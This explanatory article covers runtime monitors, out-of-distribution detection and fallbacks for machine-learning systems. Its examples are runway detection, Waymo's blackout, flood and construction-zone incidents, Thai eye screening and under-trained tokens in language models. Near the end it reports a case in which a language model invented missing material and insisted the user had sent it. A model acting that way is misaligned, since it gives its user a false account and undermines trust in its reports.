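Dario and colleagues tried all three kinds of monitor on their runway-finding system. They first discarded the training pictures that broke any of the ODD's six numerical limits on position and attitude, leaving 7,868. They trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 pictures of 22 runways and checked it during development on the other 1,458, which showed five different runways. They kept each runway's pictures in one set because pictures of the same runway look so alike that a random split would have made the check too easy.

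The monitors worked in series:

1. The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's recorded position and attitude with the six numerical limits.
2. The OOD monitor applied quantile limits to brightness, saturation, entropy and edges.
3. The network looked for the runway, and the OMS monitor checked features from its last internal layer against boxes drawn round the features of correct training detections.

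The test set had 2,212 computer-generated pictures, each showing one of 79 new runways. A detection counted as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of the area they covered together. Under this strict threshold, a predicted box that is the right size but shifted sideways can be off by at most 18% of the runway's width, or 1.4 pixels for a runway 8 pixels wide.

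The researchers used three measures, each a share of all the test pictures. Safety gain is the share on which the network was wrong and the monitor rejected the picture. Residual hazard is the share on which the network was wrong and the monitor accepted it. Availability cost is the share on which the network was right but the monitor rejected the picture anyway. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the network's error rate, which was 20.2%. (The study also reports that the network found 78.1% of the runways. With one runway per picture, that implies errors on at least 21.9%, a small mismatch that the researchers do not explain.)

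The last column gives the safety gain of a device that rejects the same number of pictures at random. Its values are calculated from the published figures and do not appear in the study.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Safety gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
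| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 7.0% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 5.6% |
| OOD and OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 5.5% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

Together the monitors caught almost half of the network's errors, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the three kinds complement one another. But they also rejected 41% of all pictures, and rejecting that many at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the pictures that all three monitors accepted, only slightly better than its 20.2% with no monitor.

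Most of the improvement over chance came from the OMS monitor, which caught almost twice as many errors as random rejection. The ODD monitor barely beat chance because the network did nearly as well outside the ODD's limits (about 78% correct) as inside them (about 80%), so the model scope S extended well beyond the assumed range A. The ODD monitor was meant to enforce the written limits rather than predict errors, so this result doesn't make it a failure. But passing its check makes a system hardly any safer, at least for departures as mild as those in the test set.

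### Fog, blur and noise

In a second experiment, the researchers corrupted the same 2,212 pictures in 15 ways (five kinds of corruption at three strengths each). The ODD monitor could not detect the corruption because the recorded position and attitude stayed the same. Four of the 15 results show how differently the other two monitors behaved.

| Corruption | Network wrong | OOD monitor: safety gain | OOD monitor: availability cost | OMS monitor: safety gain | OMS monitor: availability cost |
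|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |

The OOD monitor rejected nearly every picture with light noise, although the network was right about two-thirds of them. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such damage is rare. That is reasonable for a faulty camera, but less so for fog, which can last a whole morning.

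Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, yet the OOD monitor rejected 19% of the blurred pictures, the same share as before they were blurred. The blur presumably left the four measured properties close to their usual values. Measuring a fifth property might have exposed it, but someone would have had to anticipate that kind of blur to know which property to add.

The OMS monitor did worst on heavy noise, where it caught about one error in 17. It examines the features behind each runway that the network detects, so it may have had nothing to examine in many of these cases because the network detected no runway. The study does not report how often the network detected nothing.

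Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good predictions to be used in safety-critical systems. They deliberately chose simple detectors, so more advanced ones may perform better. Their result is stronger evidence that the task is difficult than that the three categories are limited.

A second runway study, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, broke the network's internal numbers down into 512 recurring patterns. Some, such as those that respond to runway edges and markings, appeared equally often in pictures from four sources, while others reflected the look of one source. The monitor checks each picture for 34 patterns, mostly of the first type, and rejects the picture if too few are present. It reached an AUC of 0.96, a more impressive headline figure than the first study's.

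The researchers also call this out-of-model-scope detection, but they use the term for pictures in which the network has not found the features it relies on, rather than pictures on which it errs. Their negative examples were crops from which they had removed all four corners of the runway, so the 0.96 measures how well the monitor detects a missing runway. The study did not test whether the monitor can predict errors of a few pixels when the runway is in view, though such errors matter a great deal in landing.

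### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues argue that high scores for OOD detection can mislead people about safety even when the scores are accurate. They imagined a detector that flags every unfamiliar picture and accepts every familiar one. They could simulate it exactly because they had assembled the test sets and knew where each picture came from. They then counted how many of the networks' errors it would catch, using two networks and 27 test sets.

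When the unfamiliar pictures showed objects for which the network had no label, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because it is designed to accept familiar pictures, including those the network labels wrongly. When the unfamiliar pictures were blurred, brightened or deliberately altered, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many pictures that the network labelled correctly.

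The 7% figure is probably optimistic, because it depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar pictures. A network that is right on 93% of familiar pictures makes 700 errors on 10,000 of them. If the test also has 10,000 unfamiliar pictures, the network gets all of those wrong, and a perfect OOD detector catches 93% of the total errors. If the test instead has only 100 unfamiliar pictures, the network makes 800 errors and the detector catches 100 of them, or 12.5%. The second mix is more realistic, because unfamiliar inputs are usually rare in practice.

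Guérin and colleagues also object that nobody can say exactly which pictures are unfamiliar. They cite research showing that even ordinary test pictures almost never lie between training pictures in the mathematical sense, so the only clearly familiar pictures are the training pictures themselves. It is much clearer whether the model has made an error, as long as someone knows the right answer.

They therefore propose scoring detectors by the errors they catch. Of the six detectors they compared, the box method caught the largest share of the network's errors, but it did not lead when they scored the same detectors on unfamiliar pictures. Researchers could adopt this change easily because they can keep their detectors and test sets. It would give an engineer choosing a monitor a more useful comparison, although the comparison would apply only to the kinds of error in the test.

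### Do the scores measure unfamiliarity?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a different criticism in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Softmax confidence and the energy score measure how clearly the network favours one of its labels, while distance detectors measure how unusual the features are. None of these methods measures whether the input came from a different source, and the researchers argue that this mismatch causes errors that no adjustment of the formulas can remove.

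In one experiment, researchers trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then gave it pictures of dogs. Training had not rewarded the network for computing features that separate dogs from cats, so the two groups had almost the same features. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 0.54, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. The network may also label an ordinary photograph of a dog "cat" with high confidence, because a dog has whatever features distinguish a cat from a truck.

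The opposite mistake happens when a familiar picture has several right answers. Many pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, show more than one of the listed objects. A network trained on ImageNet spreads its confidence over the labels for such a picture, so the detector wrongly flags it as unfamiliar. When the researchers tested how well the detector separated these pictures from truly unfamiliar ones, the AUC was only about 0.6.

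Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, detectors based on the output scores accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures on average when their threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. In the calculation with a million inputs, such a detector would catch fewer than 40 of the 100 bad inputs instead of 95, and would still raise about 50,000 false alarms. For a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the detectors accepted over 92% of the examples from two other collections of text.

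Li and colleagues tested the usual remedies as well.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Combine output scores with feature distances | Better on some test sets, with no consistent advantage |
| Train the network to be unsure about a set of sample outliers | Usually better detection, but over 10% less accuracy on familiar objects in altered pictures |
| Add a label for "anything else" | Worked for cans and bottles after training with cups, but not for hamsters and mice |
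| Measure uncertainty about the network's own parameters | The uncertainty shrinks as training data grow, and detection gets worse |
| Use a larger network trained on more data | Better, but part of the error remained even in a very large network |

Another remedy is to model how common each kind of input is and flag the rare ones. A small example from the paper shows why this can fail. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar inputs assigns low probability to anything far from 0, so it flags −2 as readily as 2, and its AUC is about 0.86. A detector that flags large numbers has an AUC of 0.92. It describes the familiar inputs very poorly, but it does better because the unfamiliar inputs tend to be larger. Choosing this detector, however, requires knowing something about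 the unfamiliar inputs.

These results show that the detectors offer no general guarantee, but they can still be useful. Li and colleagues accept that training on many categories usually helps, and that the methods do reasonably well on some test sets. The quantile monitor in the runway study caught every error that noise caused, so an engineer who mainly fears a noisy camera has a good reason to install a similar one if the system can tolerate the lost pictures. The evidence gives much less support for using the same monitor to protect against unfamiliar inputs of every kind.

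The two critiques also disagree about what a detector is for. Suppose a detector flags a familiar picture of a cat and a dog, and the network has labeled it wrongly. Li and colleagues would count this as a false alarm because the picture came from the usual source, while Guérin and colleagues would count it as a success. The second standard is more useful for a system that has to avoid errors. But an engineer who needs to know when the world has changed, perhaps to decide when to retrain the model, needs to know about unfamiliar inputs even when the model handles them correctly.

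### What theory allows

Fang, Li and Liu (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that, in several settings, no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone, though they say some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice.

One obstacle is that the same input may come from either source. A reading of 22 °C, for example, can come from the roof or the boiler room, so no rule can classify it correctly in both cases.

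Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that it is not enough to assume that the two sources never produce the same input. Any collection of examples has gaps, although more examples make them smaller. If the heating firm's records contain 17.1 °C and 17.2 °C but nothing between them, 17.15 °C may be a familiar temperature that has not come up yet or one that only a faulty sensor sends. The records fit both possibilities.

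Detection becomes possible under the stronger assumption that every unfamiliar input differs from every possible familiar one by more than some known distance τ. The system can then accept an input if it lies within τ of a training example and flag it otherwise. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, because none can be that close to a training example. It may flag many familiar inputs at first, but these false alarms become rarer as training examples cover more of the familiar region.

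If the familiar region also has a known maximum size, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples they need. Without such a limit, the method still succeeds eventually, but no single number of examples is enough for every case. Garov and Chaudhuri think conditions like these may explain why detectors often work on standard test sets despite the impossibility theorems. These test sets tend to pair clearly different collections of pictures.

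With τ set at 1 °C, a few dozen well-spread readings would cover the range from 5 to 40 °C for the heating model. A small photograph has 3,072 values rather than one, and the number of examples needed to cover a region can grow exponentially with the number of values. Engineers can ease this problem by measuring distance between features rather than pixels, but this relies on the network giving unfamiliar inputs features that are far from those of familiar ones, which it failed to do with the dogs and cats.

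The engineers also have to choose τ. They can't learn from familiar examples how close an unfamiliar input might come, so the choice is itself an input-range assumption. If they set τ at 1 °C and a failing sensor starts reading half a degree too high, the detector will accept every reading.

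## What a system does with an input it has flagged

After a monitor or a range check flags an input, the system still has to do something. Its fallback is what it does instead of its normal action.

The table shows how the heating system might use five common fallbacks when its sensor sends −999 on a January night. The last good reading was 7 °C.

| Fallback | What the heating system does | What this assumes |
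|---|---|---|
| Reject the input | Gives no prediction | Whatever needed the prediction can manage without it |
| Clamp it to the nearest valid value | Uses 5 °C and predicts 44 kW | The true value lies just beyond the limit that the input crossed |
| Hold the last good value | Uses 7 °C and predicts 41.6 kW | Conditions have changed little since that reading |
| Ask a human | Phones the caretaker | Somebody who knows the answer is free to give it in time |
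| Stop safely | Turns the boiler off | The building is safe with the boiler off |

Any of these assumptions can be false. Clamping works here only by luck, because −999 lies on the cold side of the range. If the maker had chosen +999 as the error code, the system would clamp it to 40 °C and supply 2 kW on a freezing night. Holding the last value is reasonable for an hour but not for a week. Turning the boiler off prevents overheating, but the pipes may freeze. Both guidance units on Ariane 5 shut down after the same error, though shutting one down was safe only while the other still worked.

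A fallback can also hide the problem. If the program passes on 5 °C without marking it as a substitute, the next program will treat it as a measurement, as some Cloudflare customers' rules did with a score of zero. The firm can avoid this by sending the flag with the number.

Engineers often chain fallbacks. The heating system might hold the last value for two hours, then phone the caretaker and supply a fixed 44 kW until he answers. The last step in the chain should depend on as little as possible, because whatever caused the flag may have disabled other things too. For example, a power cut that stops the outdoor sensor may also stop the caretaker's phone from working.

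### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

Waymo's robotaxis had a chain of fallbacks for dark traffic lights, which they treat as four-way stops. A car that asks a remote worker for confirmation stays where it is until it gets an answer. Waiting is also a fallback, and it relies on the assumption that answers come quickly enough for a stopped car to do no harm.

The power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. In its response to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo reported that some signals had gone dark by noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 3 pm it began returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. The surge in confirmation requests began at about 5 pm, and the cars left waiting at dark junctions added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm the company suspended its ride service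 and hurried to park or recall its cars. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the Commission defines as stops of at least 120 seconds in which the car can't proceed without outside help. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the car in the rest, at most 63 cases, including some in which the car had parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo knew of two cases in which police, fire or other emergency staff had moved a car themselves.

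The company added that not all the stops happened at dark signals. Some may have come from other drivers' erratic behaviour, congestion or routine causes such as a crowded merge, so 1,593 is too high a count of failures at dark junctions. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the week of the outage, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Dividing the stops by the crossings would not give a failure rate, because an unknown share of the stops had nothing to do with signals.

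The 96% figure shows that the cars could drive on once they had an answer or the way was clear, so the driving software mostly coped with dark signals. But it doesn't measure how long they blocked the road, because a car that moved after three minutes counts the same as one that moved after 40. The Commission had asked how long the stoppages lasted, but Waymo's response gives no durations.

### Why the delay grew so fast

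Suppose, for illustration, that cars send 30 requests a minute and the remote staff can answer 20. The backlog grows by 10 a minute, so after an hour 600 requests are waiting. The staff need 600 / 20 = 30 minutes to clear them, so a car that sends a request at that point will wait that long. With 19 requests a minute, the same staff would have kept up.

Suppose the 30 requests a minute come from 800 cars, each of which reaches a dark signal every four minutes and requests confirmation at 15% of those signals. The backlog won't reach 600, because a waiting car sends no new requests. It levels off when the moving cars send only 20 requests a minute. At that point about 533 cars are moving and 267, a third of the fleet, are standing at junctions for about 13 minutes each.

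A fleet of 100 cars under the same rule would send fewer than four requests a minute. The fallback would work in every outage, but that would be no evidence that it would work for 800 cars. Something like this probably happened at Waymo. In its blog post, the company explains that it set up its confirmation rule "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment", that the rule had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adapting the rule to its current scale. Each request was cautious on its own, but the design also depended on few cars making requests at the same time.

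By the end of January, Waymo had added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can act sooner. It had also added a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests. In the invented example, cutting the share of signals that prompt a request from 15% to 5% would bring the rate down to 10 a minute, and no backlog would form. But the cars would make more decisions without confirmation, so the change is safe only if most of the confirmations were unnecessary.

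Both repairs are specific to blackouts. On 4 July 2026 San Francisco had another severe traffic jam, and disabled Waymo cars were probably at least partly to blame, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026). The mayor then called on state regulators to write rules for robotaxis during large events and emergencies.

### The experts' criticism

Waymo told the Commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues the Commission needed to address in its review. Two outside experts disagreed in *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, a Reuters report published in Insurance Journal. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety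 regulator, wanted federal rules for remote operations, including a backup for catastrophic failures. Both thought companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

A permit tied to fleet size would address the weakness in the queue, because a company would have to retest its fallbacks when its fleet grows. The test would be most useful if it included many simultaneous requests, since adding cars one by one under normal conditions would not reveal the limit.

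SAE's standard on driving automation uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a vehicle should reach when it can't finish its trip. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts, so that pausing in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not stop may not qualify. In his view, a car that does this while it waits for remote help arguably belongs in level 3 of the standard, where a human has to be ready to take over, rather than level 4, where the system must reach a safe state without a human.

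Smith also speculated about what had gone wrong that evening. The power cut might have brought down the mobile networks, which could have left the cars without help. Waymo's later account points instead to a backlog of requests, which he had also suggested. He had seen other companies in the industry manage such queues badly, and he thought poor sorting could make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If car A can't move until car B does, answering A first wastes a worker's time, and a system that treats every car as independent can't determine which request to answer first.

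### Cars that slowed for floodwater and drove on

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, recognised a hazard but, unlike the cars in San Francisco, did not stop. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept it away.

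The software detected the flood, so a test that scored only the share of floods detected would have counted this as a correct result. The fault was in the response. On faster roads, the software could slow the car without stopping it, which would be sensible for a large puddle but not for water that might be impassable.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, all of which it owned, to repair a safety defect. On the day of the incident, it applied an interim remedy that used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report.

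The interim remedy was meant to keep the cars away from deep water on fast roads and did not change how they responded to water, so its safety depended on the second claim, that only expected inputs arrive. That claim proved false within weeks. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that in May a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued a flash-flood advisory. Waymo said that such alerts were only one of its inputs. One of the newspaper's staff was in a car that got stuck in water three times, once after it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and remote staff had to reverse it out twice. The company did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to flooding not caused by weather, such as a burst water main.

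The opposite mistake occurred in Austin the same month. Traffic Technology Today reports that a Waymo car stalled because of water on the road while human drivers in the next lane passed through without difficulty. A car that stopped at every wet road would avoid floods but be useless in the rain, so its response has to depend on the water's depth, which is hard to judge from the surface.

Waymo brought its San Antonio service back in September. In October it opened the service to everyone in the city, as KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) reported. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) lists faster alerts about changing weather, better detection of floodwater and changes to how the cars navigate around it. These changes deal with the water itself as well as the forecast, so they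 should also help when a water main bursts, but running the cars for weeks in dry weather doesn't test whether they work.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with road works took longer to repair. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 entries into freeway construction zones in the spring:

- On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a ramp and into construction zones planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them.
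- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

The filing gives two causes, which may have acted together. Some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, and others moved into the closed lane because they gave too much weight to avoiding another freeway hazard. Better recognition would fix only the first problem. To fix the second, the software has to rank the two dangers correctly, and its fallback for one hazard must not lead the car into another.

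In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and began to install software that addressed both causes. The software was also meant to slow the car whenever it detected that it might already be in a construction zone, a useful step because it works even if the earlier ones fail. All the driverless cars had the software by 29 June. Waymo resumed freeway driving in stages from 25 June, and by the end of July it was about to bring back its Bay Area service.

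The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car tried to pass police who were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). A driver has to understand what the officer is doing, because there are no signs or road markings to follow.

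California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department as finding "an imminent hazard to public safety" and saying that the new incidents followed corrective action for the earlier ones. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service in its other markets too. Later that month it recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. As an interim remedy, Waymo is keeping them off freeways while it works on a permanent one.

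The counts don't show whether the June software helped. There were 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, but the fleet had grown, and the number of freeway miles in each period isn't known. The rate per mile may have fallen a good deal, but not far enough for the DMV. The spring's 13 cases were also a poor guide to the next ones, because a lane closure can be signalled by things as different as a ramp sign, a gap between cones and a weaving patrol car.

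### A police officer out of sight

Waymo's second November recall covers junctions where police direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* relays Waymo's account of a crash on 8 May. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it stopped. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car's sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction.

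The car had recognised the officer and obeyed, but the instruction seems, from this account, to have lapsed when the officer disappeared from view. Holding the last good value would have been the right fallback, because an order to stop remains in force until somebody withdraws it. Uber's software made a similar mistake in Tempe when it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it changed her label. Waymo's software also needs a rule for when to stop waiting, since the officer might leave without waving the car on. Waymo began to install an update in September and finished on 6 November, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall.

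School buses have caused a longer dispute. US drivers must stop for a bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a Waymo car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus on 22 September 2025, then drove on before the arm had gone back in. Waymo updated its software that autumn. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it was in place.

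### How a good crash record fits with these failures

Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) offers some outside support for the direction of the trend. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data shows the crash rate per million miles falling.

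Even if the claims are accurate, they say little about floods or closed lanes, because those make up so little of the driving. Suppose that Waymo's cars crash at 5% of the human rate in ordinary conditions, but at ten times the human rate in some rare condition that accounts for one mile in a thousand. Their overall rate is then

0.999 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.06,

or 6% of the human rate. The company could still truthfully claim a 94% reduction. These figures are invented, and the true ones for rare conditions may be much better. The closed-lane incidents don't affect the crash record at all, since none of them ended in a collision. They worried the DMV because construction workers were present.

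The overall record matters instead for deciding when to take robotaxis off the road. If they do prevent most serious crashes, withdrawing them whenever a condition is slightly unfamiliar would lead to more injuries, because some passengers would go by ordinary car. The interim remedies limited that harm by excluding particular roads and weather rather than stopping the whole service.

### Eye screening in Thailand

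When a system rejects an input, somebody still has to deal with it, even though rejection looks like the most cautious fallback. One example is a system Google tested in Thailand, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In the existing service, nurses took and assessed the photographs, then sent them to an ophthalmologist for review. The new system was meant to give a result while the patient was still in the clinic.

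For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. The system refused photographs that it could not grade reliably, such as those that were blurred or too dark. This is a sensible safeguard, since a wrong "no disease" result could lead to someone losing their sight. But the system refused more than a fifth of the images, because the nurses were working quickly, often in rooms that they could not darken properly.

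When the system refused a picture, the patient had to see a specialist, often in another place and on another day, which for many meant travel and lost work. The nurses found refusals especially frustrating when they could see no sign of disease in the picture themselves. The fallback rested on the assumption that patients could easily see a specialist instead, but the system was introduced partly because specialists were scarce.

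The share of patients affected can be higher than the share of images, because most patients have an image taken of each eye. If a fifth of images fail and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of a patient's two images fails is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. If both images always fail together, the chance is 20%. The true figure is probably between the two, since the same nurse photographs both eyes in the same room with the same camera.

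Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 60 have disease that threatens their sight, and the system refuses 200 patients at random. About 12 of the 60 will be among them. If the clinic refers all 200, it sends 188 people on an unnecessary journey to find those 12. If half of the 200 never make the journey, about six people with serious disease go without a diagnosis. None of this appears in an accuracy figure that covers only the images the system agreed to grade. (These numbers are invented.)

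Google changed the procedure during the research so that not every patient with a refused image was sent to an ophthalmologist. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, eye specialists on the research team began to review these images alongside the patients' medical records. This spared some patients a journey, but the fallback now depended on how many images those specialists could review.

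*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports more encouraging accuracy results from a larger trial, which covered 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. The trial referred 2,412 patients (31.5%), but this total combines people with retinopathy or swelling of the retina, people with poor eyesight, and people whose images the system could not grade, so it doesn't show whether refusals had become less common.

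*Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the trial, accepts that the data support the system's robustness but finds that important questions remain about its effect on care. It lists greater objectivity in deciding which images are ungradable as one of the system's advantages. An objective rule makes refusals consistent from one nurse to the next, but it can still be too strict for the rooms where nurses work.

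As a further safeguard in the trial, regional retina specialists checked every image, so the "ask a human" fallback didn't depend on the system flagging one. This protects patients even when the system accepts an image and is confidently wrong about it, which no refusal rule can do. It is practical in a trial, but in routine use it would take up the specialists' time that the system was supposed to save.

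## Language models and agents, which accept almost any input

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Its tokeniser cuts the text into tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks), and the network predicts the next one. Developers train it on a vast collection of documents, then on examples of good answers and of requests it should refuse. An agent is a language model with access to tools, so it can also search the web, read email or run programs.

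A program that expects a temperature can reject the word "banana", but any string of tokens is valid input to a language model. Qwen3.8-27B, a model that anyone can download, has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, which allows about 10⁵⁴ different ten-token inputs. The software around a model rejects inputs above a maximum length but accepts almost everything else.

The developers still have an assumed range A, but it exists mainly in their choice of training data and tests. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 262 papers on validating agents and explains why this range is hard to write down. Engineers can describe what an ordinary component should do with each kind of input, but what it means for an agent to "escalate appropriately" depends on the context. An agent's behaviour also depends on outside services, changing data and people's replies, so it is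 harder to test under fixed conditions than an ordinary component.

Developers still make some testable assumptions. They assume that the model has learned every token, that its safety training works in every language and format, that it performs well up to the maximum input length, and that it won't obey instructions in a web page.

### Tokens the model hardly saw

Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding. A program starts with single characters or bytes, finds the pair that most often occurs side by side in a collection of text, and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full. A username that appears 50,000 times in a forum archive, for example, may get its own token. If the developers then train the model on text that leaves out the forum, the token stays in the vocabulary but never appears in the training data.

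The network represents each token by a list of numbers, called its embedding. In many models, training improves a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the training text. Otherwise, the embedding keeps its starting value or shrinks towards zero, depending on the training method. When somebody later types a token that never appeared, such as a username, the network receives numbers that contain no information about it.

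In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) looked for under-trained tokens by ranking every token by how closely its embedding resembled an untrained one. They then prompted the model to repeat each token in the top 2%, and counted a token as under-trained if the model still gave it a probability below 1%. On OLMo, this shortcut found 175 of the 191 under-trained tokens they found by testing almost the whole vocabulary. In most of the models they examined, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary failed this test.

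Land and Bartolo also found more failures when developers reused a tokeniser with different training data. GPT-NeoX's developers built its tokeniser from the model's training data, and 10 of 993 suspicious tokens failed. OLMo's developers reused that tokeniser with different data, and 178 of 993 failed. The two models differ in other ways, but the same pattern appeared elsewhere, with models that reused a large outside tokeniser and trained on different data among the worst.

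Under-trained tokens have causes other than reuse. Byte-pair encoding builds long tokens by joining shorter ones, and it keeps the intermediate pieces. One older vocabulary contains both "TheNitromeFan" and "TheNitrome", and the shorter token hardly ever occurs alone. A string can also become a token if a single file repeats it often enough. *From Where Words Come* (2026) found that variable names and their parts made up 44% of the under-trained tokens in StarCoder2, a model for writing code. It argues that developers can prevent many of these by giving large code repositories less influence on the tokeniser.

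Newer models still have trouble with some tokens. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the full vocabularies of ten downloadable models by asking each model to repeat every token, spell it and count its characters. The table gives the results for four of the models.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Failed to repeat | Failed at least one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 6.8% | 11.9% |
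| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 7.9% | 13.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 8.3% | 13.8% |

These percentages are much higher than those from 2024, but they don't show that the problem has grown. Land and Bartolo left out tokens that represent only part of a character and counted only severe failures, while Tang and colleagues included these tokens and required an exact answer.

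Their repair gives better evidence about the cause. For each failing token, they looked for other tokens that spell the same text. For example, a model that received "fortawesome" as one token described a game about building forts, but it correctly described an icon library when it received the name as more familiar tokens. Substituting tokens in this way fixed 85% of the failing tokens across the ten models. The substitution changed neither the text nor the network, so these failures depended on how the tokeniser had split the text.

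That doesn't prove that every failing token was under-trained, since any word may be easier to spell when it is split into short pieces. But the repair also worked for 82% of the tokens that had failed the repetition task, and ease of spelling is a less convincing explanation there. On tasks closer to real use, such as copying text and completing code, the repair raised average accuracy on inputs with failing tokens from 45% to 68%. Developers have to rebuild the list of replacements whenever they retrain the model.

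Hruss's *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, treated an incomplete message as complete. The user had written "see the below" with nothing below it, and the model made up the missing material, then insisted that the user had sent it. Tang and colleagues also cite this report as evidence that the problem of under-trained tokens persists, but every word in the message was common, so an under-trained token is an unlikely explanation.

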